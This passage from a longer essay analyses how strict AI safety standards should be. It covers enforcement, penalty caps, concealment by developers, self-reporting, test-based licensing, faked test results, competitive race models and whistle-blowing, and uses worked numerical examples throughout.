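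This is a strong argument for lenient standards, but it assumes a single firm whose costs the regulator knows. Arguedas left open what happens when firms differ, but noted that the best policy might then include partial compliance, as it does in our worked example. A standard that every developer obeyed would achieve a net benefit of at most 0.5, even if enforcing it were free. The graduated penalty achieves 0.62, or 0.56 if fines are costly to collect, with almost every developer violating the standard. To get the same result with full compliance, the regulator would have to set a different standard for each developer, which would require knowing each developer's costs.

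### Standards that tighten over time

A regulator may also plan to tighten a standard gradually. In *Optimal Pollution Standards and Non-Compliance in a Dynamic Framework*, Arguedas, Cabo and Martín-Herrán modelled a firm that can invest in cleaner equipment while the regulator adjusts the limit over time. If the fine rises with the square of the violation, the best limit starts lenient and becomes stricter as the firm's equipment improves. The firm always exceeds the limit, but by less and less. In single-period models with such a fine, a tighter limit always increases the violation.

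In the basic version of the model, tightening the limit doesn't cause the improvement, because the limit has no direct effect on the firm's investment. The firm invests to reduce its future fines, and the limit tightens as the firm makes progress. A tighter limit does induce more investment in a second version, where the regulator reduces the fine for firms that invest. A regulator that copies the schedule of limits without the reduced fine should not expect the limits to speed up investment.

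In the model, a very strict standard can be useful even if the firm never meets it. If fines cost nothing to collect and match the damage from pollution, a permanent limit of zero makes the firm behave exactly as it should, because it pays for all the harm it causes.

### Limits on penalties

Regulators often can't choose the fine. Arguedas and colleagues observe that the structure of fines tends to be less flexible than the standard. For example, the EPA issued a general permit for industrial stormwater in 1995 and tightened it in 2000, 2008 and 2013, while all the permit programmes under the Clean Water Act shared the same general structure of sanctions. Such an agency has to choose the best standard for the existing penalties. If those penalties rise steeply, the best standard may be a strict one that firms break.

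Legal caps on fines, which some AI statutes also contain, weaken the case for strict standards because a graduated penalty stops rising once it reaches the cap. In the worked example, suppose the graduated penalty is capped at an expected value of 0.25, the same as the original lump-sum penalty. A developer will then provide no safety and pay 0.25 if its safety costs and expected penalty would otherwise total more than that. At a standard of 1, two-thirds of developers provide no safety, and the net benefit is 0.25 instead of 0.5. The best standard is about 0.71, the strictest at which every developer still provides some safety, and its net benefit is about 0.39.

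A cap can therefore make a weaker standard the better choice where a stricter one would otherwise be. The cap would have to be about 1.6, more than six times as high, to keep every developer from giving up at a standard of 1.79. Firms with few assets face a lower cap of their own, so tightening the standard could make rich developers safer while poor ones give up.

It may also be hard to raise fines to make up for infrequent inspections. In principle, a regulator that catches one violation in four can make the fine four times as large. According to *Legal Standards and Incomplete Monitoring* (2022), regulators often can't adjust fines this way when the law sets a general duty such as reasonable care (what lawyers call a "standard") rather than a precise rule. Incomplete monitoring therefore leads to more violations of general duties than of precise rules. A regulator that can't adjust the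 fine may get more compliance by spelling out what the duty requires.

### Enforcement costs and corruption

Even a regulator that can set the maximum fine has to pay for inspections. *Legal Standards, Enforcement and Corruption* (Immordino and Pagano, 2003) models a government that chooses a standard and how much to spend enforcing it, when fines can't exceed what firms are able to pay. A stricter standard costs firms more to meet, so the government must detect violations more often to deter them. Each extra unit of enforcement spending also raises the chance of detection by less than the one before. The cost of enforcement therefore rises faster and faster with the standard, and the best standard is lower than it would be if enforcement were free.

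For example, let a standard *s* be worth *s* to society and cost each firm *s*²/2, so the first-best standard is 1. Let the chance of detection be the square root of enforcement spending. If the largest possible fine is 1, the best standard is about 0.68. If the largest fine is 2, the government needs less enforcement for any given standard, and the best standard rises to about 0.85. Higher fines also went with stricter standards in the earlier example with a lump-sum penalty.

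Corruption, by contrast, lowers the best standard. In the model, officials can demand bribes from violators to not report them, but they can also threaten honest firms with false reports. An honest firm may pay to avoid the trouble and risk of proving its innocence, so obeying the standard saves it less. If an honest firm has to pay half as much as a violator, the best standard in the example falls from 0.68 to 0.5.

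Immordino and Pagano compared environmental standards across countries and found that they tend to be stricter where income per head is higher and laxer where corruption is greater. Their model predicts both patterns for a government that pursues the public interest. The correlation with income is weak evidence for the model's account of enforcement, because people in richer countries may simply want a cleaner environment. The correlation with corruption is stronger evidence, because a rival theory holds that corrupt officials favour strict rules as a source of bribes. But that theory doesn't necessarily predict stricter standards wherever corruption is greater. In the model, a government that wants only bribes eventually relaxes its standards as corruption grows, to avoid driving the firms that pay the bribes out of business.

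### Agency budgets

A legislature and an agency with different aims often share decisions about enforcement. Garvie and Keeler (1994) studied how an agency with limited powers and resources divides its effort. Jones and Scotchmer (1990) considered how a legislature should fund an agency that gives more weight to the benefits of compliance than to its costs. Their paper, *The social cost of uniform regulatory standards in a hierarchical government*, is the published version of the work on uniform standards discussed earlier.

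Besides a limited budget, *The Social Cost of Uniform Regulatory Standards* proposes letting the agency keep part of the penalties it collects. The paper also finds that if the agency has good information about firms' compliance costs, the right budget can make the effects of this bias very small, presumably because an agency that is short of money and knows those costs would concentrate on the firms that can comply most cheaply.

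On this view, a legislature may deliberately provide too little money for full compliance, in which case a low compliance rate is no reason to relax the standard. The argument applies only if the firms that are not made to comply are those with the highest costs. It also relies on the net-benefit criterion, because a legislature that cared only about harm would have no reason to spare those firms.

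## What changes when the regulator cannot observe safety directly?

When a regulator cannot observe safety directly, a developer can spend money on concealment, which avoids detection or reduces a penalty without improving safety. A stricter standard puts more money at stake for violators, so it may lead them to spend more on concealment and less on safety. The models so far mostly leave this out, because they assume that an inspection reveals how safe a developer is and that a violator then pays the full fine.

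### Lawyers as a substitute for safety

*Regulatory standards, noncompliance and enforcement* (Kambhu, 1989), as described in Heyes's 2000 survey, models a firm that violates a standard and can reduce its fine by becoming safer or by hiring good lawyers. A stricter standard can lead the firm to rely more on lawyers.

Suppose a developer's expected fine is $1 million for each point by which it falls short of the standard. The first point of safety costs almost nothing and each further point costs $20,000 more than the last, so the fiftieth costs $1 million. The developer can also hire lawyers for $10 million who halve any fine.

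| Standard | Lawyers? | Safety | Cost of safety | Cost of lawyers | Expected fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | No | 50 | $25m | $0 | $5m | $30m |
| 55 | Yes | 25 | $6.25m | $10m | $15m | $31.25m |
| 80 | No | 50 | $25m | $0 | $30m | $55m |
| 80 | Yes | 25 | $6.25m | $10m | $27.5m | $43.75m |

The lawyers cost the developer more than they save under a standard of 55, but they are worth hiring under a standard of 80. With them, each point it falls short of the standard costs it only $500,000, so it stops at 25 points of safety, where the next point would cost more than $500,000. Lowering the standard from 80 to 55 would double this violator's safety, from 25 points to 50.

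In Kambhu's model, the developer can spend any amount *h* on concealment, which leaves it paying a share *b*(*h*) of its fine. If it provides safety *a*, and the fine is *f* per unit of shortfall, it minimises

*c*(*a*) + *h* + *b*(*h*) × *f* × (*s* − *a*).

The cheapest combination satisfies two conditions:

*c*′(*a*) = *f* × *b*(*h*)

−*b*′(*h*) × *f* × (*s* − *a*) = 1.

The condition for safety is the same as for any violator, except that lawyers reduce the fine saved by each extra unit of safety. The condition for concealment is that the developer spends on lawyers until the last dollar saves one dollar in fines.

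The standard *s* appears only in the condition for concealment. Tightening the standard increases the shortfall, so another dollar spent on lawyers saves the developer more than a dollar in fines. The developer therefore spends more on lawyers and pays a smaller share of its fine. Each unit of safety then saves it less money, so it provides less safety. In effect, concealment turns a proportional fine into one whose marginal rate falls as the shortfall grows.

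Heyes pointed out that this result depends on the proportional fine. If the fine rises more steeply with the shortfall, a tighter standard also gives violators a direct reason to become safer, which may or may not outweigh the effect of concealment. Suppose the expected fine in the example is $20,000 times the square of the shortfall. Raising the standard from 55 to 80 would then increase safety from about 37 to 53 without lawyers, but only to 40 with them. An analyst who ignored concealment would still prefer the right standard in this case, but would expect about five times the actual improvement.

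Kambhu used the model to justify the informal "shadow" standards that regulators reportedly often apply. Legal challenges are common in the United States. Heyes quotes William Reilly, a former head of the EPA, as saying that four out of five of his decisions ended up in court. Heyes also describes a related model by Nowell and Shogren, in which firms can contest penalties for illegal dumping. In that model, for a given level of output, heavier fines could increase illegal dumping, while cheaper legal disposal would always reduce it.

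### More inspections or more thorough ones

Firms can also invest in concealment before an inspector arrives. Heyes (1994), in *Environmental Enforcement When 'Inspectability' Is Endogenous*, modelled a firm that can choose how easy it is to inspect, for instance by using more or less transparent technology. Some firms try to limit inspectors' powers instead. Heyes cites a large American chemical company that challenged the EPA's use of aerial photography in a case that reached the Supreme Court, which in 1986 restricted the agency to standard photographic equipment.

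The firm in his model spends *e* on preventing violations and buys *n* units of concealment at a price of β each. It minimises

*e* + β*n* + π(*e*) × μ × *p*(*t*, *n*) × *f*,

where π(*e*) is the chance of a violation, μ the chance of an inspection and *f* the fine. The chance that an inspection finds the violation, *p*, rises with its thoroughness *t* and falls with concealment.

If the firm could not change *n*, more frequent inspections, more thorough inspections or higher fines would each make it take more care. When it can, only more thorough inspections are certain to do so. For example, suppose each extra $1 million spent on concealment halves the chance that an inspection finds a violation. If the regulator doubles the number of inspections, the firm spends another $1 million on concealment. Its chance of being caught stays the same, so it takes no more care than before.

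More frequent inspections or higher fines increase care only if each extra dollar spent on concealment reduces the chance of discovery by a smaller percentage than the last one did. If each extra dollar reduces it by a larger percentage, they make the firm less careful. Heyes assumed that more thorough inspections make concealment less effective, so the firm spends less on it and this problem doesn't arise. He advised regulators to inspect more thoroughly, and possibly less often, especially in industries where firms have a lot of control over how easy they are to inspect.

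These effects may take years to appear if concealment depends on equipment that firms seldom replace. More frequent inspections would then work well at first but less well as firms switched to equipment that is harder to inspect, a decline Heyes called "regulatory fade". More thorough inspections would become more effective over time. A regulator who compared the two policies after a year could therefore choose the wrong one.

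This model has one fixed standard and treats violations as all-or-nothing, so it cannot rank two standards. But it weakens the argument that a regulator should strengthen enforcement instead of relaxing the standard, because extra inspections and higher fines may achieve less than the earlier examples assumed.

### Mechanism design

A regulator can also try to write rules that make honesty worthwhile. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to do this when people know something relevant that the rule-maker does not. Economists call this private information a person's type. A developer's type might be its cost of providing safety.

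Suppose safety costs some developers $200,000 a point and others $1 million a point. The regulator can verify safety scores but not costs, and would like scores of 80 from low-cost developers and 50 from high-cost ones. If it asked developers about their costs and set their standards accordingly, they would all claim to have high costs.

The regulator could instead let each developer choose between a standard of 80 with no fee and a standard of 50 with a fee. A low-cost developer would spend $16 million to score 80 and $10 million to score 50, so it chooses 80 if the fee is more than $6 million. A high-cost developer would spend $80 million to score 80 and $50 million to score 50, so it chooses 50 if the fee is less than $30 million. A fee between $6 million and $30 million therefore makes the rule incentive-compatible, meaning that each developer does best by choosing the standard meant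 for it.

Developers must also be better off following the rule than leaving the market, a requirement called the participation constraint. A high-cost developer whose business is worth $60 million before safety costs will leave if the fee is above $10 million. The fee therefore has to be between $6 million and $10 million. By offering this choice, the regulator gets full compliance and different levels of safety from different developers. It needs to know what the possible costs are, but not which developer has which.

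The number of possible rules is unlimited, but the revelation principle makes them easier to search. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) credits the principle to Gibbard and Myerson. If a regulator can achieve an outcome with some set of rules, however complicated, it can also achieve that outcome by asking developers for their types under a rule that makes telling the truth their best option. The regulator can promise to do for each developer whatever that developer would have done under the complicated rules, so the developer has no reason to lie. To show that no rule can achieve an outcome, it is therefore enough to show that no truthful rule can. Arguedas's replacement of a strict limit that a firm breaks with a lenient one that it obeys has a similar logic.

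### Self-reporting

A regulator can apply the same idea to violations by asking developers to report their own. The standard analysis is Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). Suppose the fine for a violation is $40 million and the chance of an inspection is 25%, so the expected penalty is $10 million. The regulator then lets any developer that reports its own violation pay a guaranteed fine of just under $10 million instead. Violators do slightly better by reporting, and violating a standard is almost as costly as before.

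Heyes summarises two advantages of self-reporting that Kaplow and Shavell found. The regulator saves money because it does not have to detect violators that report themselves. If five of ten developers violate the standard and report it, inspectors need to check only a quarter of the other five. Violators that dislike risk also benefit, because they face a certain fine instead of an uncertain one. Neither advantage makes any developer safer, but if violators report themselves, the regulator would know the true compliance rate, which it needs to compare standards.

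With self-reporting, the regulator also imposes more fines. In the example, it would fine an average of 1.25 developers without self-reporting but fines all five with it, though each pays less. According to Heyes, Malik (1993) also found that self-reporting leads the regulator to audit firms less often but punish them more often, in a model where audits and sanctions are both costly and monitoring is sometimes wrong. Whether self-reporting is worthwhile then depends on the relative costs of audits and sanctions, the accuracy of monitoring and how much pollution control the regulator wants.

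Heavy fines can discourage reporting. Heyes describes a model by Livernois and McKenna in which a firm that reports a breakdown in its pollution controls also has to repair them. If the fine for the breakdown is too high, firms don't report it and leave the equipment broken, so a higher fine can reduce compliance.

Harford (1987), in *Self-Reporting of Pollution and the Firm's Behavior under Imperfectly Enforceable Regulations*, found a similar conflict. In his model, a firm pays a fine for any violation it reports and an additional penalty if the regulator catches it under-reporting. If the fine is proportional to the violation and the firm reports at least part of it, changing the standard again has no effect on pollution, and neither does punishing false reports more severely. Raising the fine rate reduces pollution, but it probably also widens the gap between what the firm emits and what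 it reports.

The EPA's experience suggests that firms may mostly report minor violations. Its Audit Policy reduces punitive fines for firms that promptly disclose and correct violations they discover themselves. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) found that these self-reported violations were typically minor compared with those the agency found through ordinary enforcement, and more likely to concern reporting requirements. A regulator that used voluntary disclosures to estimate compliance could therefore miss the most serious shortfalls.

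### Enforcing AI rules using test results

AI regulators may have to judge a model only by its behaviour, because developers often treat its inner workings as trade secrets. Singh and colleagues asked when a regulator with only this evidence can keep every non-compliant developer out of the market without also losing compliant ones.

In their model, a developer pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence from a menu. The licence determines the highest price it can charge for its service, which depends on its test results and cannot exceed a fixed cap. Each developer knows how likely its system is to produce each possible result. This set of probabilities, called its evidence distribution, is its type. The menu has to satisfy two conditions:

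- No licence allows a non-compliant developer to recover the entry fee on average.
- Every compliant developer can find a licence that earns it more than the fee on average.

Singh and colleagues proved that such a menu exists exactly when the evidence distributions that break the rule form a closed and convex set. A set is convex if it contains every random mixture of its members. It is closed if it contains its boundary, so a rule with a 60% threshold for passing must count a score of exactly 60% as a failure.

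To see why convexity matters, suppose a rule requires scores above 60% on each of two safety tests. One model scores 90% and 40%, and another scores 40% and 90%, so both fail. A developer that answers each question with one of these models, chosen at random, will score about 65% on both tests and pass without improving either model.

Suppose the entry fee is $10 million and a licence would earn this developer $12 million on average. A mixture's expected earnings are the average of what its two models would earn separately with the same licence. At least one of the failing models would therefore earn $12 million or more on its own, so a non-compliant developer could profitably enter the market. The regulator can prevent this only by withdrawing every licence that would be profitable for a developer scoring 65% on both tests. But that would also exclude a developer whose single model scores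 65% on both, because its service produces the same evidence as the mixture.

When the set of failing models is closed and convex, no mixture of them can pass. The regulator can then draw a straight boundary between any compliant developer and all the non-compliant ones, and write a licence that is profitable only on that developer's side.

Each test in the example would satisfy the condition by itself, because a mixture of models that score 60% or less on a test also scores 60% or less on it. The problem arises when the tests are combined into a checklist, where a developer fails if it fails either one. Singh and colleagues suggest two ways to repair such a rule. The first is to treat every mixture of failing models as a failure. A model that scores 100% and 60% fails, as does one that scores 60% and 100%, and mixing them equally gives 80% on both tests, so the repaired rule requires an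 average above 80%. The second is to use a more lenient measure, such as requiring an average above 60%.

| Rule | Scores of 65% and 65% | Scores of 90% and 40% | Scores of 85% and 85% | Enforceable without losing compliant developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 60% on each test | Pass | Fail | Pass | No |
| Average above 80% | Fail | Fail | Pass | Yes |
| Average above 60% | Pass | Pass | Pass | Yes |

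A regulator can enforce either average, but neither is equivalent to the checklist. The stricter one excludes some developers that satisfy the checklist, and the weaker one admits some that don't. In this model, developers that fail the standard stay out of the market, so a regulator who cared only about harm would choose the stricter average. A regulator who also valued the excluded developers' services might choose the weaker one. The argument for the stricter average is less convincing if developers can operate without a licence.

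Singh and colleagues tested their result in simulations. In one, a developer mixed three prohibited distributions equally. A regulator who compared the mixture with each prohibited distribution separately granted a licence, while one who also checked for mixtures did not. Another simulation used bird photographs. In the training data, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water, so a model can learn to recognise the background instead of the bird. The developer whose training made its model less reliant on backgrounds eventually earned the maximum of 250, while the one with ordinary training did not recover its fee of 15.

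These simulations show that the licences can work when developers behave as the theory assumes. The theorem applies to developers that maximise expected profit, know their own evidence distributions and are unaffected by what their rivals do. A developer that misjudges its own model might enter the market when the theory predicts it would stay out.

### Pass marks when developers can fake results

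Singh and colleagues also assume that test results come from the service the developer actually sells. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, studied tests whose results the party being tested can fake at a cost, as in car emissions testing. They found that the best pass mark is higher than the standard the regulator wants to enforce.

Suppose the regulator wants to approve only developers with a true safety score of at least 50. Approval is worth $10 million to a developer, and exaggerating its score costs $500,000 a point, so it will exaggerate by up to 20 points. If the pass mark is 50, every developer with a true score above 30 can profitably pass. If the regulator raises the pass mark to 70, a developer with a true score of 49 would have to spend $10.5 million to pass, so it doesn't try. A developer with a true score of 55 spends $7.5 million on exaggeration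 and passes. All developers with a true score of at least 50 therefore pass, and no others do.

The regulator cannot achieve this if faking is too cheap. Suppose scores can't exceed 100 and exaggeration costs only $150,000 a point. Even with a pass mark of 100, any developer with a true score above 33 would profit from faking a pass. The best test then keeps the pass mark at 100 but also approves some failing developers at random, just often enough to remove their incentive to cheat. For example, a developer with a true score of 40 would spend $9 million to fake a score of 100 and come out $1 million ahead. If the test approves 10% of developers who honestly score 40, this developer can expect the same gain without cheating, and the regulator approves it only 10% of the time instead of every time.

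If faking is cheaper still, the best test also rejects some developers that meet the standard. If faking is free, the test provides no useful information, so the regulator has to approve every developer or none based on what it already believed.

This result is an exception to the revelation principle as stated above, which assumes that lying costs nothing. The best test leads some compliant developers to exaggerate, and a test that everyone took honestly would do worse. Exaggeration is useful here because it costs more for developers further below the pass mark.

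The higher pass mark imposes costs on developers that are already safe enough. In the example, a developer with a true score of exactly 50 spends the whole $10 million that approval is worth to it. A regulator who cares only about harm can ignore this cost, but one who wants the greatest net benefit has to weigh it against the harm from approving unsafe developers.

The regulator also needs to know how much it costs developers to exaggerate their scores. If it sets the pass mark at 70 and exaggeration actually costs $250,000 a point, every developer with a true score above 30 can profitably pass. If exaggeration costs $1 million a point, developers with true scores between 50 and 60 fail even though they meet the standard.

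Raising the requirement made concealment more attractive in Kambhu's model, because violators faced larger fines and so saved more by concealing. Here, a higher pass mark makes faking less attractive, because a higher score costs more to fake and approval is still worth $10 million. Perez-Richet and Skreta also take each developer's true safety as given, so their result supports a higher pass mark as a way to identify safe developers but doesn't show that it would make developers safer.

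A regulator can improve the test by detecting how much a developer has faked. Perez-Richet and Skreta showed that the regulator can then give less weight to a good result the more faking it detects, which makes faking less worthwhile. This generally requires more than two possible results, so that the regulator can discount a result gradually. Detection helps most when faking takes few resources, and when faking takes none, the test can provide useful information only if the regulator can detect the faking.

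## How does one developer's violation affect the others?

When one developer violates a standard, complying can become more expensive for its rivals. The violator saves money and can release its AI systems sooner, so developers that still comply may lose customers to it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, notes that firms that invest heavily in reducing risks may be at a disadvantage against those that prioritise speed. The models so far leave out this effect because, in them, each developer's cost of complying does not depend on what the others do.

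Suppose a developer that complies bears two costs. One is the direct cost of meeting the standard, *k*, which is higher for a stricter standard. The other is the business it loses to violators, which equals 0.8 times the share of its rivals that violate. Suppose also that the expected penalty for violating is 1.

| Standard | Direct cost *k* | Total cost if all rivals comply | Total cost if all rivals violate | Stable outcomes |
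|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.95 | Everyone complies |
| Strict | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 | Everyone complies, or everyone violates |

Under the weak standard, complying always costs a developer less than the penalty, whatever its rivals do. Under the strict standard, a developer complies if fewer than 62.5% of its rivals violate and violates if more do. Universal compliance and universal violation are therefore both stable under the strict standard, and the regulator can't tell from costs and penalties alone which will happen. Assuming violators provide no safety, a strict standard that requires twice as much safety as the weak one produces more on average only if the chance of universal compliance is above 50%.

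The outcome under the strict standard also depends on whether developers are already complying. An expected penalty of just over 0.5 is enough to keep everyone complying, but once everyone violates, the regulator needs a penalty above 1.3 to restore compliance. *Cutting Corners or Saving Lives?* finds a milder version of this in its drug-company model, where restoring compliance takes a somewhat larger incentive than maintaining it because recovery from near-total violation is slow. It suggests rewarding compliance with benefits such as priority review vouchers, which entitle a drug company to a faster review. In the example, a reward worth more than 0.3 to each complier would make complying worthwhile even if all rivals violated.

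The regulator could also restore compliance by temporarily relaxing the standard to one that everyone would meet, then returning to the strict one. This works only if developers expect their rivals to keep complying when the standard tightens.

### Chain reactions

If developers have different costs, violations may spread through only part of an industry. Suppose ten developers have direct compliance costs of 1.05, 0.95, 0.85 and so on, down to 0.15. Only the first has a cost above the expected penalty of 1, so a regulator who ignored competition would predict one violation. But each violator raises the cost of complying for the other nine by about 0.09. The second developer's cost rises from 0.95 to 1.04, so it also violates. With two violators, the third developer's cost rises from 0.85 to 1.03, so it violates too. The fourth and fifth follow for the same reason, but the sixth complies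 because its cost reaches only 0.99. In total, five developers violate the standard, four of them only because others do.

Relaxing the standard enough to lower every direct cost by 0.1 would prevent all five violations, because the first developer would comply and the chain would never start. The earlier condition for delivered safety still applies, but the number of violators must include developers that violate the standard because others do. In a large industry with costs spread as evenly as in this example, each initial violation leads to five in total. Competition therefore strengthens the case for a weaker standard when violators provide no safety.

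### Race models

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of competitive pressure on AI safety, in which *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, so *e* measures how much teams mind losing to one another. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

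Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Each then has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. But if it would have won anyway, it has made a disaster more likely, at an expected cost of ε/*n*. These effects balance when

*s* = μ/(*e* × *n*),

or at full safety if this is more than 1. With μ = 2 and *e* = 1, two teams both choose full safety. Five teams choose 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. If those five teams minded losing half as much, they would choose 0.8.

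The model has no regulator, but we can add one. Suppose there are five teams, μ = 2 and *e* = 1, and a team that violates the standard faces a lump-sum expected penalty of 0.015.

- If the standard is 0.7 and the other four teams comply, a team gains at most about 0.011 by violating, so it complies. If the others choose 0.4, complying would cost it about 0.018, so it also violates.
- If the standard is 0.5, violating gains a team no more than 0.003 in either case, so it complies.

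The race therefore works like the example at the start of this section. The weaker standard yields 0.5, while the stricter one yields 0.7 or 0.4, depending on what the teams expect of one another.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that a race can become more dangerous when every team knows every team's capabilities. The leader is then only as careful as its lead allows, and takes almost no precautions if it is barely ahead. By contrast, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found that hidden capabilities make a safe pace harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time, and both lose everything if a disaster happens. The results probably differ mainly because teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose once and cannot respond to one another. Publishing capabilities is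 therefore more likely to help if developers can slow down or speed up in response.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, too, firms can end up either racing or keeping a safe pace when the risk of disaster is intermediate. At lower risk they race, and at higher risk they can sustain a safe pace but constant racing is no longer an equilibrium. Firms hold back because they fear a shared disaster, not because a regulator makes them.

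Some recent models include enforcement. *Trust or Check?* (2026), an evolutionary model of AI users and creators, finds that creators have robust incentives to be safe only if monitoring is affordable and penalties are meaningful. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) studies two countries that agree to restrain AI development, where the response to cheating is to resume the race. Neither paper shows how strict a domestic safety standard should be.

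Experimental evidence also suggests that unsafe behaviour spreads. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people play a repeated race game. In the two-player version, described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a company advances one step each round if it chooses safe development and one and a half if it chooses unsafe development. The company ahead at the end wins a prize, but each unsafe choice increases a company's own risk of a setback, which works like an expected penalty that grows with the number of violations. Always playing safe and always playing unsafe are both stable when the maximum risk is between about 52% and 92%.

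In an experiment, participants responded to their opponent's previous choices, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. This suggests that trailing developers may be the first to violate a standard, even if their compliance costs are no higher than the leader's. But participants had much less at stake than companies do, so the results are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size.

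### Whistle-blowing

Violations can also spread by making punishment less likely. Acemoglu and Jackson (2017), in *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws*, studied laws that depend on people reporting one another. They cite 2014 figures from an association of fraud examiners, in which 42.2% of frauds were first detected through tips and 2.2% by law enforcement agencies.

In their model, each firm has a preferred level of risk, θ, between 0 and 1, and chooses how much risk to take. The law bans any risk above a limit *L*, so a lower limit is stricter. Each firm then pairs at random with another, such as a company whose component goes into the same product. If the firm ends up with risk *B* and its partner with *B*ₘ, it loses

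*a*(*B* − θ)² + (1 − *a*)(*B* − *B*ₘ)²

from departing from its own preference and from being mismatched with its partner. It also suffers harm from the risks that other firms take.

The regulator observes any given pair of firms with probability η. A violator that is caught pays a fine and has to reduce its risk to *L*. If the regulator doesn't observe a pair, a law-abiding firm always reports a partner that breaks the law, because the correction reduces both the mismatch and the harm the firm suffers. Firms that break the law can't report anyone, because an investigation would expose them too.

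A violator's chance of being caught is therefore η + (1 − η) × the compliance rate. If the regulator observes 10% of pairs and 90% of firms comply, that chance is 91%. If only 20% comply, it is 28%. The expected value of a $10 million fine falls from $9.1 million to $2.8 million, though neither the fine nor the number of inspectors has changed. Universal compliance is always an equilibrium, because a lone violator would certainly have a compliant partner. But if the fine is too small, there are also equilibria in which many firms violate.

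In Acemoglu and Jackson's model, when the law tightens slightly in the equilibrium with the most violations, firms that still obey take less risk. Others start to violate because obeying has become more burdensome. Existing violators also take slightly less risk. A violator must correct its behaviour if its partner is law-abiding, so it chooses its risk to suit a partner that is also a violator. The new violators are more moderate than the existing ones, so that partner is now likely to be more moderate.

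Suppose firms care equally about their own preference and matching their partner, and preferences are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If firms with preferences above 0.8 violate the law, their average preference is 0.9, and a firm that prefers 0.9 takes a risk of 0.9. If a tighter law leads all firms with preferences above 0.6 to violate, the average falls to 0.8, and the same firm lowers its risk to 0.85. But a firm that prefers 0.7 switches from obeying the law to taking a risk of 0.75, so average risk across all firms can rise or fall. Average risk can also jump when the law becomes just strict enough for widespread violation to sustain itself, in which case relaxing the law slightly can restore full compliance.

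The result reverses if firms suffer enough harm from their partner's risk. A tighter law then increases compliance, because firms obey so that they can report. Violations are also more common when violators can choose one another as partners. An AI developer that skipped safety tests might prefer a supplier that did the same, which would leave fewer people with both the knowledge and the incentive to report it.

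Forced correction favours strict standards because a violator that is caught must then meet the standard. In the earlier example, five of ten developers met a standard of 80 and the rest did nothing. If each violator had an even chance of having a law-abiding partner that reported it, half of the violators would have to raise their safety to 80. Average safety would rise from 40 to 60, above the 50 from the weaker standard that everyone obeyed. The break-even compliance rate for least harm would fall from 62.5% to about 39%. This assumes that the regulator can correct a violation before it causes harm, which may be impossible once a developer has released a model.

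An excessively strict law can also weaken the enforcement of other laws. Acemoglu and Jackson showed this by adding a second law to their model, in which a firm that breaks either law can't report violations of either. If the second law is very strict, so many firms break it and lose the ability to report that compliance with the first law falls. A second law about as strict as the first has the opposite effect, because firms that obey it can report violations of both. Granting amnesty to violators that report others would make violators less likely to stay silent.

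### Sudden and gradual tightening

In a second version of the model, new firms partner with firms from the previous generation, which only have to obey the law that was in force when they started. This can make a sudden tightening fail. Suppose older firms take risks of about 0.5 and the law suddenly lowers the limit to 0.3. If an older firm reports a new partner that also takes a risk of 0.5, the partner has to reduce its risk to 0.3 and the two no longer match, so the older firm stays silent. New firms expect this, and they all ignore the law. Some later firms obey, but violations persist because there are many violators that can't report anyone.

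If the regulator instead lowers the limit in small steps, each generation can obey the new limit and still behave much like its older partners. Its behaviour then becomes the norm for the next generation. The limit can reach 0.3 with everyone complying throughout. The same final limit can therefore produce full compliance or widespread violation, depending on how the regulator introduces it.

Acemoglu and Jackson proved this for cases where the regulator catches few violations itself, firms care much more about matching their partners than about their own preferences, and new firms consider only their dealings with the previous generation. Gradual tightening has less of an advantage if the regulator catches most violations itself or firms have little need to match their partners.

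In the working-paper version, Acemoglu and Jackson (2014) gave the example of duelling in France. Louis XIII banned it in 1626, and he and his successor, Louis XIV, executed officers for taking part. But one historian counted 10,000 duels among French officers, with more than 4,000 deaths, in the last 30 years of Louis XIV's reign. The authorities relied on reports from participants and witnesses, many of whom accepted duelling. The example fits the model's account of why a ban can fail, but doesn't show that a gradual ban would have worked.

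### Standards for only part of the supply chain

A weak standard can also reduce safety when everyone obeys it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models an upstream developer that builds a general-purpose AI model and a downstream firm that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening.

The regulator first announces a minimum safety level for one or both firms. The firms then agree how to divide the revenue. Next, the upstream developer chooses a safety level *x*, and the downstream firm raises it to a final level *y*. In the simplest version, the revenue equals *y*, the upstream developer's cost is *x*² and the downstream firm's cost is (*y* − *x*)². Either firm can walk away, and then both earn nothing.

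Suppose the two firms split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each firm adds safety until another unit would cost more than its half of the extra revenue. Each adds 0.25, so the final safety level is 0.5 and each firm earns a profit of about 0.19.

Now suppose the regulator requires the downstream firm to deliver at least 0.4. The product already exceeds this level, but the upstream developer can now provide no safety and rely on the downstream firm to make up the difference. The downstream firm complies rather than walking away, because reaching 0.4 costs it 0.16 and brings in 0.2 in revenue. The upstream developer also receives 0.2 and spends nothing, so it earns more than before. Final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

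| Upstream minimum | Downstream minimum | Upstream safety | Final safety | Upstream profit | Downstream profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| None | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| None | 1 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

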